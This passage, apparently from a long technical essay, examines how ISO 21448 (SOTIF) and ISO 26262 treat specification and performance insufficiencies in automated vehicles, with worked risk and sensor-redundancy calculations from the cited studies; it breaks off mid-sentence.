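For the handbrake, analysts suppose that the engine speeds up without the driver touching the accelerator, which leads them to the air conditioning as a possible cause. For the pedestrian detector, they would suppose that the car brakes at less than 6 m/s², and would quickly think of rain, ice, wet leaves, worn tyres and a downhill slope. The method depends on somebody noticing the assumption and on people who know the subject. Checking requirements in general also depends on such people, according to *Domain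 Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025).

According to *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024), ISO 21448 contains general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for identifying specification insufficiencies. The standard does mention known potential insufficiencies "based on external information or lessons learnt" (quoted in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG*, 2025), which helps with gaps that somebody has already found. Czarnecki and Kuwajima are more critical, since they find no concrete method in the standard for identifying functional insufficiencies of either kind from a system's architecture.

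### The Risk Management Core

Salem and colleagues propose the Risk Management Core, a general procedure for comparing the risk a system poses with the risk that society accepts. Analysts start with known sources of hazards, a catalogue of driving scenarios and a criterion for acceptable risk. They identify hazardous events in the scenarios, estimate the risk of each and compare it with the criterion. If the risk is too high, they specify measures to reduce it and repeat the process until the risk is acceptable.

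To apply the procedure to a behaviour specification, Salem and colleagues define T as the target behaviour, which is everything the specification requires of the car, and H as all hazardous behaviour. The overlap, T ∩ H, is behaviour that is both specified and hazardous, while the rest of H, H \ T, is hazardous behaviour that departs from the specification.

The work then proceeds in two rounds:

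1. In the first round, analysts assume that the car does exactly what the specification prescribes. They express the target behaviour as facts and if-then rules, look for anything hazardous in it, and estimate the risk. If the risk exceeds the criterion, they set safety goals and add requirements to the specification. Where a requirement would be technically or economically infeasible, they can choose another measure, such as a narrower operational design domain. They then analyse the changed specification again.
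2. In the second round, they look for triggering conditions that could make the car depart from the specification, and add the risk of these departures to what remains from the first round. The total has to be below the criterion. Any new safety mechanism sends them back to the first round, because it adds behaviour that could itself be hazardous.

ISO 26262's hazard analysis looks for departures from an item definition, so it has no counterpart to the first round. Salem and colleagues show what that round adds with an example in which an automated van in a town approaches a marked and signposted crosswalk before a T-junction. They derive the van's target behaviour from three rules based on the German traffic code: if a crosswalk has markings and a sign, it is valid; if a pedestrian is near the crosswalk, they intend to use it; and if a pedestrian intends to use a crosswalk that the van is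 approaching, the van must stop and let them cross.

These rules do not endanger a pedestrian who uses the crosswalk. The analysts then vary the scene so that the pedestrian crosses the road between the van and the crosswalk. The pedestrian is now too far from the crosswalk to count as near it, so no rule requires the van to stop, and it continues at its target speed and hits the pedestrian. Salem and colleagues attribute this hazardous event to a specification insufficiency, because whoever formalised the target behaviour had not considered people who cross away from the crosswalk.

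They next estimate the risk, using figures they invented to demonstrate the method. A fleet of 1,000 vans operates in Berlin for 22 hours a day, or about 8 million hours a year. Each van has three near misses a year with pedestrians at crosswalks, and one in 3,000 of these incidents is fatal. That makes one death a year across the fleet, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation.

The criterion is that the vans must be safer than human drivers. Berlin recorded one fatal pedestrian accident at a crosswalk from 2006 to 2011. At an average speed of 24 km/h, people drive about 359 million hours a year on the city's roads, which gives 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour of driving. The vans' rate is about 270 times as high, so the specification fails. (The published equation has an annual mileage of 8.623 million kilometres, but the result requires 8.623 billion. With the printed figure, the vans would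 come out safer than human drivers.) A single death in six years would be a weak basis for comparison even if the vans' figures were real.

The analysts therefore set the goal of preventing collisions between vehicles and vulnerable road users at crosswalks. They extend the specification to cover people who cross irregularly. They also require the van to detect reliably whether a pedestrian near a crosswalk intends to cross, using both the pedestrian's position and the surrounding traffic. To write the detailed rules, they would study foreseeable irregular behaviour, for example in court cases. In the second round, they consider a van that should stop but doesn't because it fails to detect the pedestrian.

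The new requirement closes the gap in the specification by requiring better perception and prediction from the van. Salem and colleagues consider this feasible with current prediction algorithms, but a van that cannot infer intentions reliably would now have a performance insufficiency instead of an incomplete specification.

The method also leaves the hardest part to the analysts. They thought of moving the pedestrian away from the crosswalk themselves, and nothing in the procedure would have made them do so. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the scenario catalogue, which has two entries in this example, and they leave the risk from an incomplete catalogue out of their analysis. The method does provide an explicit step at which someone has to ask whether the prescribed behaviour is itself dangerous.

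However, that step would not catch the 35-metre detector. The specification requires the car to stop for the pedestrian, so the collision is a departure from the target behaviour and belongs to the second round. To find its cause, analysts would have to apply the method again to the system's architecture, which Salem and colleagues mention as a later application.

### Whether a specification can be complete enough before launch

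Koopman and Widen doubt that any method of this kind can make the specification complete enough, before a car goes on sale, to leave no unreasonable risk. They accept that ISO acknowledges gaps in requirements and expects developers to find hazards by repeated experiment, but they object that ISO still presumes developers can reach that level of completeness before deployment. This may be impossible if the hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, with very many different hazards that each occur very rarely.

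When a specification has many rare flaws, correcting the ones found in testing may barely improve safety. Suppose a specification handles 10,000 kinds of situation dangerously, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million hours on average. The car then meets one of them about every 10,000 hours. A test fleet that drives a million hours will meet about 100, nearly all of different kinds. If the engineers correct the specification for every one, about 9,900 kinds remain, and the rate of dangerous situations falls by only about 1%.

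ISO expects developers to keep working on the specification after launch. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the standard as a loop, in which developers add each modification to the specification and design and start the process again. ISO also requires them to monitor the cars in operation, and any new problems go back into the same process. This fits Lutz and Mikulski's observation that engineers keep discovering requirements after deployment.

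Koopman and Widen grant that the standard allows for this, so the dispute is mainly about what a developer can claim on the day of release. ISO has a better defence on this point than they acknowledge, because an acceptance criterion limits the rate of harm and does not require a list of every hazard. In the hypothetical example, the testers know from their 100 encounters that dangerous situations occur about once every 10,000 hours, even though they have never seen most kinds of dangerous situation. They therefore know not to launch if that rate is too high.

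This defence weakens as the events become rarer. The rate that Salem and colleagues calculated for human drivers at Berlin's crosswalks corresponds to one death in about 2 billion hours of driving, more than any test fleet will complete before launch. Developers therefore have to rely on models and assumptions about situations they have not seen, and the assumptions may have the same gaps as the specification. Field monitoring will eventually reveal some of these gaps, but possibly only after someone has died.

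Koopman and Widen's objection is therefore strongest for rare, fatal situations. Among other things, they suggest replacing the analysis of every hazard with general constraints on behaviour. For example, a car might have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software calculates. Such a rule covers many situations that nobody has listed, though it will sometimes be wrong too.

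They also prefer the approach of UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Developers may expect the risk to be acceptable at launch, but they have to recognise that this expectation is substantially uncertain. They must track safety performance indicators, measurements that can show whether the expectation holds, and use field feedback to keep improving the system.

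## Performance insufficiencies

A complete and correct specification can still require more than the car can deliver. For example, every current perception system eventually violates the 50-metre pedestrian requirement from Werling and colleagues. Engineers therefore learn little from a single violation. They need to know how often violations occur, under which conditions, and whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

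### Limits of sensors, computers, actuators and learned detectors

Sensors have limited range and resolution. For example, a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view has 32 pixels per degree. A person half a metre wide covers about 18 pixels at 50 metres but only 6 at 150 metres. At some distance the image no longer contains enough detail to tell a person from a post, and better software can only partly make up for that. Glare from low sun can also blind a camera, regardless of how far away the object is.

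*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, a 2026 paper on sensor and system design for level 4 vehicles, points out that a perception capability may remain available overall but be insufficient in one region around the vehicle. For instance, a lidar on the roof may not detect a child standing right next to the bumper.

Computers take time to process objects, and a busy street has more of them. At 60 km/h, a car travels another 1.7 metres for each extra tenth of a second this takes. Actuators also have limits. Brakes can only slow a car so quickly, and the stopping distance also depends on the road.

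A learned detector has no comparable figure on a data sheet, so developers describe its capability with statistics from test images, such as the share of pedestrians it misses and how often it reports one who isn't there. They can usually reduce the misses by accepting detections with lower confidence, but the car may then brake more often when nothing is there. The statistics hold only for scenes like those in the test, and a detector that generalises poorly can do much worse elsewhere. Training normally counts a missed person on a distant pavement as much as one directly in front of the car, unless developers weight the examples by severity.

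*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) extends ISO's causal chain one step back to "safety concerns", its term for the sources of functional insufficiencies in a neural network. One such concern is brittleness, where small changes to the input can change the output. For example, someone sticks an adversarial patch (a pattern designed to confuse the network) in the scene, which triggers the insufficiency and makes the network miss a stop sign. The missed sign is the output insufficiency, and the car's failure to stop is the hazardous behaviour. Poor generalisation can have the same effect when the network meets an unfamiliar sign that requires stopping. If the network mistakes this sign for another that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

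### Why an identical replacement fails too

Replacing a camera fixes a cracked lens, but if the camera cannot pick out a dark coat at dusk, a new one of the same model will not do so either. The second problem is a functional insufficiency, which *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes as an inherent limitation that specific circumstances expose. The paper, which proposes an architecture for handling such insufficiencies, identifies them as the dominant cause of disengagements (when the system stops driving or the safety driver takes over) in tests of automated driving.

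The same unit also fails again when the conditions return, though not necessarily every time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a detector's faults are systematic but its input is partly random. The trained network doesn't change between trips, but camera noise varies from frame to frame and no two pedestrians look alike. The detector therefore has a repeatable miss rate under given conditions, although the individual misses vary.

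Ageing complicates this comparison because sensors can wear out, although software does not. Werling and colleagues suggest a model with a changing failure rate where this matters. Replacing a camera with a new one of the same model helps if the old one has lost sensitivity after eight years, but not if it was never sensitive enough. Engineers also can't tell a performance insufficiency from a software bug by replacing parts, since every copy of the software has the same bug.

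### Sorting insufficiencies by sensor and condition

Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, published in the journal Vehicles, divide performance insufficiencies in perception into three categories, from the most general to the most specific:

| Category | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | An effect on perception, whatever the type of sensor | Reduced field of view |
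| Technology | The same effect in one type of sensor | Lidar data without any points beyond a set distance |
| Triggering condition | The effect of one condition on one type of sensor | Snowfall in lidar data, or rain in a camera image |

Generic performance insufficiencies include light disturbance, misalignment, lower resolution, lower accuracy and slower processing. For lidar, adding random points to the data can simulate light disturbance from mirrors or water on the street, and adding noise can simulate the effect of a dirty housing. When testers inject a triggering condition such as snow, they have to apply it to all the car's sensors at once and in equal detail, or the results will be inaccurate.

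Sensor misalignment fits the category of performance insufficiencies less well than the others. If a pothole knocks a sensor out of position, the sensor has changed since it left the factory, and realigning it fixes the problem. That is closer to damage than to a limit of the technology.

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues restricted how far a vehicle with a top speed of 80 km/h could see as it approached an obstacle. It did not collide when it could see 45 metres or more. At 30 metres the probability of a collision was 0.66, and at 20 or 15 metres it was 1. Noise had a more gradual effect. At noise densities of 0.75% and above, the vehicle always behaved hazardously, but it hit the obstacle only at the highest density they tried, 5.97%. Whether 0.75% noise is tolerable depends on whether the developers count hazardous behaviour or collisions.

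They also estimated the risk at each level of visibility by combining its frequency with the probability and severity of a collision. Visibility of 20 metres carried more risk than 15 metres because they assumed that 15 metres was rarer. But their frequencies fall by the same factor, about 2.7, from each level to the next. This suggests that the frequencies come from a convenient curve rather than weather records, so the ranking only illustrates the method.

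### Estimating how often redundant sensors fail

Most automated vehicles combine several sensors, so engineers need to estimate how often the combination fails. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes when at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. With this two-out-of-three voting, the car still brakes if only one sensor misses the pedestrian, and a false alarm from one sensor isn't enough to make it brake. In 1,000 representative encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice.

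The sensor with no misses may still miss someone in the next thousand encounters. To allow for this, the calculation starts from the assumption that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and updates this with the test results. The average of the updated distribution is

p = (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002 for the three sensors. The voter fails when at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If their misses are independent, the probability of this is

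P = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1.1 in 100,000. The last term corrects for encounters in which all three sensors miss the pedestrian, because the first three terms each count them once.

If engineers tested only the complete system, without using any knowledge of its design, they would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. The calculation reduces the data needed by a factor of 100, but only if the sensors fail independently.

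### When sensors fail together

Suppose instead that each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians in rain and none in other weather, and that 1% of encounters happen in rain. Each sensor then misses an average of 1 pedestrian in 2,000. An engineer who assumes the sensors fail independently and puts this average into the formula will predict about 0.075 voter failures per 100,000 encounters.

In rain, however, the probability that at least two sensors miss the pedestrian is 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³, or 0.725%. Since 1% of encounters happen in rain, the voter fails about 7 times in 100,000 encounters overall. This is roughly 100 times the estimate that assumed independent misses, although the engineer had the correct miss rate for every sensor.

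Even this calculation assumes that the sensors miss pedestrians independently in rain. If all three always missed the same people, the voter would fail 50 times in 100,000 encounters. A test of 1,000 encounters would probably not expose the problem. It would include about ten encounters in rain, and even if the sensors missed pedestrians independently in those, there is a 93% chance that the voter would get all 1,000 right.

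Shared causes of this kind are common. According to Werling and colleagues, radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and also makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances. Werling and colleagues argue that using different types of sensor reduces these shared influences but cannot eliminate them, so engineers have to model them.

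*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently under isolated conditions, such as when sunlight blinds a camera but the radar continues to measure distance. The assumption may not hold when software delays or freezes the data before the system combines them. Calibration errors can also make objects appear in the wrong place while every sensor seems to work normally. Sensors are only partly redundant, because each provides different information. If only the camera can read a traffic sign, the other two sensors cannot override a wrong reading.

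To find out which conditions matter, testers have to vary them deliberately, preferably in combination. Werling and colleagues show this by simulating how far away a sensor detects a vehicle that is partly blocking the lane. They vary the vehicle's sideways offset, its orientation, the automated car's speed and the rain. Orientation seems not to matter in 100 runs that change one factor at a time, but it clearly has an effect in 96 runs that cover all 16 combinations of high and low values.

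The data came from a known formula, in which orientation affects the detection distance only when the automated car is driving fast. The first experiment varied orientation only at low speed, so it could not show this effect. Testers who look for triggering conditions one at a time can therefore miss a condition that combines two circumstances.

### From a limit on harm to a target for a detector

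Developers need a threshold to judge whether a measured failure rate makes the performance insufficient. ISO defines both an acceptance criterion and a validation target, which is a value that developers use to argue that they have met the criterion. A target could be an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The criterion can also come from a comparison. For example, developers of a lane-keeping assistant might compare the effect of an unwanted steering intervention with that of a gust of side wind.

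Werling and colleagues object that ISO 21448 is vague about how to turn a criterion for the whole vehicle into a requirement for a component. They add that ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's newer guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, assumes that somebody has already done this.

Their own derivation begins with human drivers. In their illustrative statistics, people cause 10 deaths in a billion hours of driving. The developers allow a tenth of that rate, one death in a billion hours, for a single scenario, in which a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane. The car meets this scenario once every 50 hours. If it fails to react, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. The highest acceptable probability of failing to react is therefore

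10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one failure in 2 million encounters. To demonstrate this directly, testers would have to stage about 2 million encounters without a failure, which is impractical.

Two-out-of-three voting makes the target easier to meet. If the three sensors are equally good and fail independently, each can miss about 1 vehicle in 2,450 and the system will still meet the target. Roughly 2,450 encounters without a miss would support that figure. If all their misses fall within the same 1% of encounters, as in the rain example, each sensor can miss only about 1 vehicle in 24,500.

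The sensors with 0, 1 and 2 misses in 1,000 encounters would not be good enough, because their combined failure probability is about 22 times the limit. (When Werling and colleagues apply these test results to the blocked lane, they print each sensor's failure probability ten times too low. With the printed figures, the voter would meet the target.)

Developers of a learned detector also have to define what they are measuring. A requirement to detect pedestrians is too vague until they decide who counts as a pedestrian, how far away the person may be, and how much of them may be hidden. Developers also have to state what they assume about the camera image and about later stages that might correct the detector's errors. Work in the early 2020s proposed writing such requirements as contracts that guarantee a certain detector performance as long as the assumptions hold.

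One suggested target was for 95% of inputs to lead to a correct detection with high confidence and for the remaining errors to be spread evenly across all scenarios. Each sensor in the rain example detects 99.95% of pedestrians overall but would fail the second condition, because all its misses happen in the same weather.

A percentage of correct detections is still only loosely related to crashes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's hazardous error patterns allow a target that is more directly related. In their braking example, developers could limit how often the detector misses 19 or more of the 150 frames, and set a stricter limit for missing about 35 or more, because the crash could then fall into the highest severity class.

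Werling and colleagues record the distance at which each sensor detects the object, because even a late detection may prevent a collision or reduce the impact speed. They also advise against scoring detection as pass or fail at a fixed distance. With a cut-off at 50 metres, detecting a pedestrian at 49 metres would count as a complete failure.

These targets depend on how developers divide the total acceptable risk among scenarios, and Werling and colleagues expect that division to change during development as the developers learn how well the system performs. A detector that misses its target could then become acceptable without improving, because the developers have allowed more risk in its scenario and less in others. This is legitimate if the total risk stays within the criterion and the other scenarios turn out safer than planned.

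Developers can also change what the car does. For example, Werling and colleagues calculate how reliable a car would have to be to change lanes automatically, and find the figure unrealistic for the planned sensors. They recommend removing the lane-change function, so that the sensors don't have to be that reliable.

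## How the two insufficiencies differ from ISO 26262 faults

A detector that cannot recognize dark coats resembles one with a software bug. In both cases, every copy has the weakness, the same conditions tend to expose it, and engineers must change the design to remove it. ISO acknowledges the resemblance in the introduction to ISO 21448: "One could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults."

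ISO treats functional insufficiencies separately from faults because they need different measures. Engineers fix an ordinary bug by correcting the faulty code and checking that the program now meets its specification. With a functional insufficiency, the specification itself may be wrong, or the weakness may be impossible to remove completely. ISO's examples of suitable measures include changing what the vehicle does, setting new performance requirements for a sensor, testing the system under suspected triggering conditions, and monitoring incidents once customers are driving the car.

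Insufficiencies need different measures from ISO 26262 faults, which is a good reason to have separate procedures but a weaker reason to deny that insufficiencies are faults. Random hardware faults and systematic faults also need different measures, yet both count as faults under ISO 26262. Some of the measures also overlap. ISO lists technical reviews and simulation tests for SOTIF, and software developers use both against bugs.

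ISO describes the subject of ISO 21448 as hazardous behaviour in systems that are free from "the faults addressed in the ISO 26262 series", so a broader definition of a fault in ISO 26262 narrows the scope of ISO 21448.

### What deviates from what

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, which it defines as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent" (quoted by Koopman and Widen), where the item is the system under analysis. This definition requires a deviation, so an analyst has to identify what deviates and what it deviates from.

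If the specification of the whole vehicle is insufficient, the vehicle's hazardous behaviour doesn't deviate from it. The car that hits a pothole at full speed is doing what its item definition prescribes. Analysts under ISO 26262 work from that definition, so they can't compare the car with an intention that nobody wrote down, even though the behaviour arguably departs from what the engineers intended.

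With a performance insufficiency, by contrast, the specification may require the car to brake for pedestrians, but the camera misses one in a dark coat and the car drives on. Werling and colleagues remark in a footnote that the intended behaviour "is certainly not to misdetect a pedestrian". ISO 26262 addresses malfunctioning behaviour, which it defines as "failure or unintended behavior" with respect to design intent. Read literally, that definition means a performance insufficiency can cause malfunctioning behaviour even when nothing has broken.

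The definition of a fault is less clear on this point, because a fault has to be an abnormal condition and it is hard to say whether a camera's ordinary weakness at dusk is abnormal. Every camera of that model has the weakness, but that alone doesn't make it normal, since a software bug is a fault even though every copy of the program has it. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 defined a related word, anomaly, as a "condition that deviates from expectations", according to the marked-up comparison of the two editions of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). Those expectations could come from specifications, standards or experience. The camera's weakness may be normal if engineers expect it to match its data sheet, but it is an anomaly if they expect the camera to see a person whom a human driver would see.

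ISO 26262 describes a failure as the termination of an intended behaviour. A camera that loses sensitivity with age fits this description because it stops doing something it used to do. A camera that could never detect dark coats has not lost any behaviour, which favours treating insufficiencies separately from faults. However, a bug present in the code since the first release has not terminated any behaviour either, and it is still considered a fault.

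The same standard defines a systematic failure as one that is deterministically related to a certain cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the production process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. A weak camera fits the part about design changes, because engineers have to replace it with a better model or change how the car drives. It is less clear that its failures are deterministic, because individual misses vary with camera noise, or that they can be eliminated, because even a better camera will eventually miss someone.

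These arguments are hard to settle because of how ISO 26262 defines an error. Czarnecki and Kuwajima quote the definition as a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and "the true, specified or theoretically correct value or condition". These reference values can differ. Suppose a requirement allows a detector to miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the detector misses exactly that many. Each miss is an error relative to the true value, even though the detector meets its specification.

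The same applies to the detector with the 35-metre requirement. If it does not report a pedestrian at 40 metres, its output is incorrect, even though the requirement allows this. An insufficient specification for an element can therefore also lead to an error, and to a vehicle that violates its own specification. The two insufficiencies differ most when the specification of the whole vehicle is wrong, because every value in the system may then be correct.

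How engineers can judge an element's output also depends on its task. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that perception has a ground truth, meaning the actual positions of the objects around the car, but planning does not. Engineers can only judge a planned manoeuvre by its quality or by how far it departs from the policy they want the car to follow. If that policy is dangerous and the planner follows it, they will find no departure.

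The first edition of ISO 26262 excluded nominal performance, which made this argument simpler. Nominal performance is roughly how well a system works when nothing is wrong with it, so it includes a camera's weakness at dusk. ISO deleted the exclusion from Part 1 in 2018, although drafts of other parts still contain it. The scope of Part 1 now relies on the term "malfunctioning behaviour", which can be read to include a failure to detect a pedestrian.

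### Five causes of one late detection

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane, and the car reacts too late to stop. Its detector is a conventional program whose rules engineers wrote by hand. At least five things could have gone wrong:

| Cause | Why the car reacts late | Classification under ISO's division | Contested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip | A memory error changes a stored distance of 16 metres to 80 | Random hardware fault (ISO 26262) | No |
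| Unit-conversion bug | The code treats a distance in feet as metres, so the pedestrian seems 3.3 times as far away | Systematic fault (ISO 26262) | Rarely |
| Requirement set too short | The detector meets its 35-metre requirement, but the road is wet | Insufficiency of specification (ISO 21448) | Yes |
| Glare | Low sun hides the pedestrian from the camera until the car is close | Performance insufficiency (ISO 21448) | Yes |
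| Misaligned or dirty sensor | The camera points too low, or dirt covers part of the lens | Depends on how the sensor got into this state | Yes, more than the others |

The bit flip changed a single bit worth 64, so the memory no longer holds the value the program stored.

The unit-conversion bug is nearly as clear, provided the specification asked for metres. But the document describing the connection between the sensor and the computer may not have stated a unit. The sensor's developers could then supply feet while the programmers expected metres, and neither group would have violated the specification. The wrong number would be the same, but its cause would be an insufficiency of specification. Investigators cannot distinguish the two cases by looking only at the code.

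How to classify a detection range requirement that is too short is contested, because the detector meets its own specification but the car doesn't meet the requirement to stop for pedestrians. ISO 21448 classifies the cause as an insufficiency of specification in an element. ISO 26262 arguably covers it too, since ISO lists requirements specification among the development activities that influence functional safety. If engineers start from a correct requirement to stop for pedestrians and derive too short a detection range, a reviewer could reasonably call the result a systematic fault, introduced while they were following ISO 26262.

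The dispute over glare is about the word "abnormal". The camera is in the same condition as on any other evening, which supports ISO's classification. But if the operational design domain includes driving towards a low sun, the designers wanted the car to see the pedestrian, and it did not. The classification also depends on the individual camera. If the anti-glare coating was left off at the factory, the camera has a production fault, even though its image looks just as washed out.

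The last row of the table combines several different histories:

- A pothole has bent the camera's bracket. This is damage.
- The factory has aligned the camera wrongly on every car. This is a systematic fault from production.
- The bracket meets its specification, but the engineers underestimated the vibration it would have to withstand. This is an insufficiency of specification. ISO mentions a related case, in which a sensor's location and mounting matter for SOTIF because vibration can make its output noisy.
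- Mud covers the lens. The camera works again after a wash, so this resembles rain or glare more than damage.

Researchers who test SOTIF by injecting misalignment and dirt into sensor data have good reason to treat both as performance insufficiencies, because they want to know how the car copes with bad data. But someone who has to prevent the misalignment needs to know what caused it.

### Causes that both standards claim

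A table in the introduction to ISO 21448 shows which standards cover which causes of hazardous events. ISO assigns faults to ISO 26262, and it assigns functional insufficiencies, including those of algorithms based on artificial intelligence (AI), to ISO 21448. It assigns three external causes to both. The examples below are hypothetical, and show how each could lead to either standard:

| External cause | A case for ISO 26262 | A case for ISO 21448 |
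|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable misuse | An inattentive driver doesn't notice that a failed chip has switched off the steering assistant | A driver uses a motorway function in a town |
| Active infrastructure, communication between vehicles, and external systems | A failing receiver in the car corrupts a message from a traffic light | The message arrives intact but describes roadworks that ended yesterday |
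| Surroundings, such as weather, other road users and electromagnetic interference | Interference changes a signal inside the car | Heavy rain shortens the distance at which the radar detects vehicles |

ISO also lists other standards in the last two rows, including IEC 61508 for external systems and several on electromagnetic interference. The external cause alone therefore doesn't determine the classification. Analysts have to trace its effect into the car to determine whether it put a part into an abnormal condition or only exposed a limitation the part always had.

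This works well for rain and interference but less well for the muddy lens. Mud changes the camera's condition, at least until someone washes it, without breaking anything. An engineer could defend either classification, and the table gives no basis for choosing between them.

### The older and wider meaning of "fault"

Computer scientists who study dependability, which includes reliability and safety, use "fault" much more broadly. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues wanted a common vocabulary that standards organisations could also use, and their *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

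They judge a system by its function, meaning what people intend it to do, and treat the specification as a possibly wrong description of that function. A system can therefore fail either by not complying with its specification or by complying with one that describes the function inadequately. The second kind of failure reveals a specification fault, which can be something omitted or something wrongly included, such as an unwarranted assumption. The car with no rule for potholes and the 35-metre detector both have specification faults in this sense. By contrast, ISO 21448 defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality.

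Avižienis and colleagues accept that if the specification isn't the final standard, people may recognise a failure only after it has happened, from its consequences. Failures can then be "subjective and disputable". A company and a victim's family might disagree about whether the car had failed, and they could not settle it from the documents alone.

Performance insufficiencies fit this vocabulary too. Some development faults are deliberate. These arise when engineers make a trade-off to save money or preserve performance and realise only later that it was a bad decision. Choosing a cheap camera that is inadequate at dusk could be such a fault. If no available camera is good enough, the fault is harder to identify, though it could lie in the decision to let the car drive at dusk.

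Avižienis and colleagues also describe a close counterpart to the triggering condition. An external fault, such as radiation or an intruder's attack, usually does harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that makes the harm possible. Their hardware example is a lack of shielding that a physical disturbance "exploits". Low sun and a camera prone to glare form a similar pair, but ISO would not call either a fault.

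IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO adapted ISO 26262, also covers specification errors. The International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) lists incorrect specifications and omissions from the safety requirements among the sources of dangerous failures, alongside random hardware failures and software errors, and says that the standard contains requirements to minimise all of these. An article on an early draft of the standard in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia counts errors in the requirements specification as systematic faults.

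The guide's main example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis might show that the blade must stop within one second after someone lifts the cover 5 millimetres. If the analysts had mistakenly allowed three seconds, a brake that met that limit could still let the blade injure an operator. Under IEC 61508, that mistake belongs to functional safety. The equivalent mistake in the specification of an automated car is an insufficiency of specification, which ISO assigns to SOTIF.

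Werling and colleagues likewise write that, outside the car industry, defining a safe intended functionality and dealing with insufficient sensors are important parts of functional safety. They find the terms "functional safety" and "safety of the intended functionality" misleading from level 3 upwards and avoid both in their framework. Long before ISO 21448, Avižienis and colleagues had complained about the "unnecessarily confusing introduction of purportedly 'new' concepts" for threats that already had names. They were writing about computing in general, but critics of SOTIF's vocabulary could make the same complaint.

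### One framework or two

ISO calls functional safety and SOTIF complementary and describes measures for each in its own standard. The strongest practical argument for separate standards is based on the ISO 26262 principle that developers resolve every error they identify. If they had to treat each missed pedestrian as a systematic fault under this principle, they could never finish. ISO 21448 instead lets them show that the risk from the remaining misses is acceptable.

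Werling and colleagues, from BMW, the safety consultancy exida, the engineering firm Eracons and the Technical University of Munich, also want to change the rules. They object that developers have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent. Teams do the same work twice where the standards overlap, and each team may assume that the other is responsible at the point where one standard's scope ends and the other's begins. A misaligned camera is a plausible example, if the functional safety team regards it as a sensing limitation and the SOTIF team regards it as damage.

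Werling and colleagues also see a gap that better coordination would not close. ISO 26262 requires developers to write and validate a functional safety concept, which states how the vehicle will avoid a hazard, and a technical one, which states how the hardware and software will do it. Werling and colleagues say they cannot determine how to validate these concepts with the standard's measures when the sensors are noisy. A concept that relies on detecting a stopped car will sometimes fail in tests even though every part is working, and the standard sets no acceptable rate for such failures. ISO 21448 does use rates, but not within ISO 26262's safety concepts.

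They believe that dividing the problem between the two standards causes no such trouble up to level 2, because each standard covers its own part, as with the lane-keeping assistant and its force limiter. From level 3, both standards set strict requirements for the same perception components.

Werling and colleagues acknowledge that the measures against faults and performance problems differ, which is the reason ISO gives for the separation. They reply that large parts of the development work are identical, or could be, and that a leaner process is also safer. BMW obtained regulatory approval for its level 3 system using their framework, so a unified process is feasible, at least for a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. They do not compare BMW's project with one that followed the two standards separately, so their claim that a unified process is safer depends on the plausible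 idea that people make fewer mistakes in a simpler process.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima take a middle position, in which component insufficiencies fall under both standards. They think ISO 26262 doesn't yet cover those of AI components well enough, whereas ISO 21448 explicitly includes them. They describe ISO 26262 as dealing with deviations from specified behaviour, which would leave a wrong specification for the whole vehicle to ISO 21448.

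This matches the definitions better than ISO's table does. An insufficient component usually causes the vehicle to depart from its specification, and the wording of ISO 26262 can cover the result, but an insufficient vehicle specification usually doesn't cause such a departure. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also use the older vocabulary when they refer to "safety faults" that stem from insufficiencies. They adapt fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes, to show sequences of missed detections. Engineers can evidently use the same tools for faults and insufficiencies, even if the measures that follow are different.

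### AI components rated below any ASIL

The separation can also mislead some engineers into skipping an analysis because they take a QM rating to mean that a function is harmless. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), who work at the chip company Qualcomm, argue against this conclusion in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. They focus mainly on AI perception components, and they promise case studies but work through only one.

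In this case, a level 2 system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception software checks whether the car is inside the operational design domain. The car is on a road outside the domain that resembles a motorway and runs close to one. The software wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers hands-off driving, which the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

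Abbaspour and colleagues first analyse this as an unintended activation under ISO 26262. They rate severity at S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive), exposure at E2 (low probability) and controllability at C2 (normally controllable). For severity S2, the ratings combine as follows:

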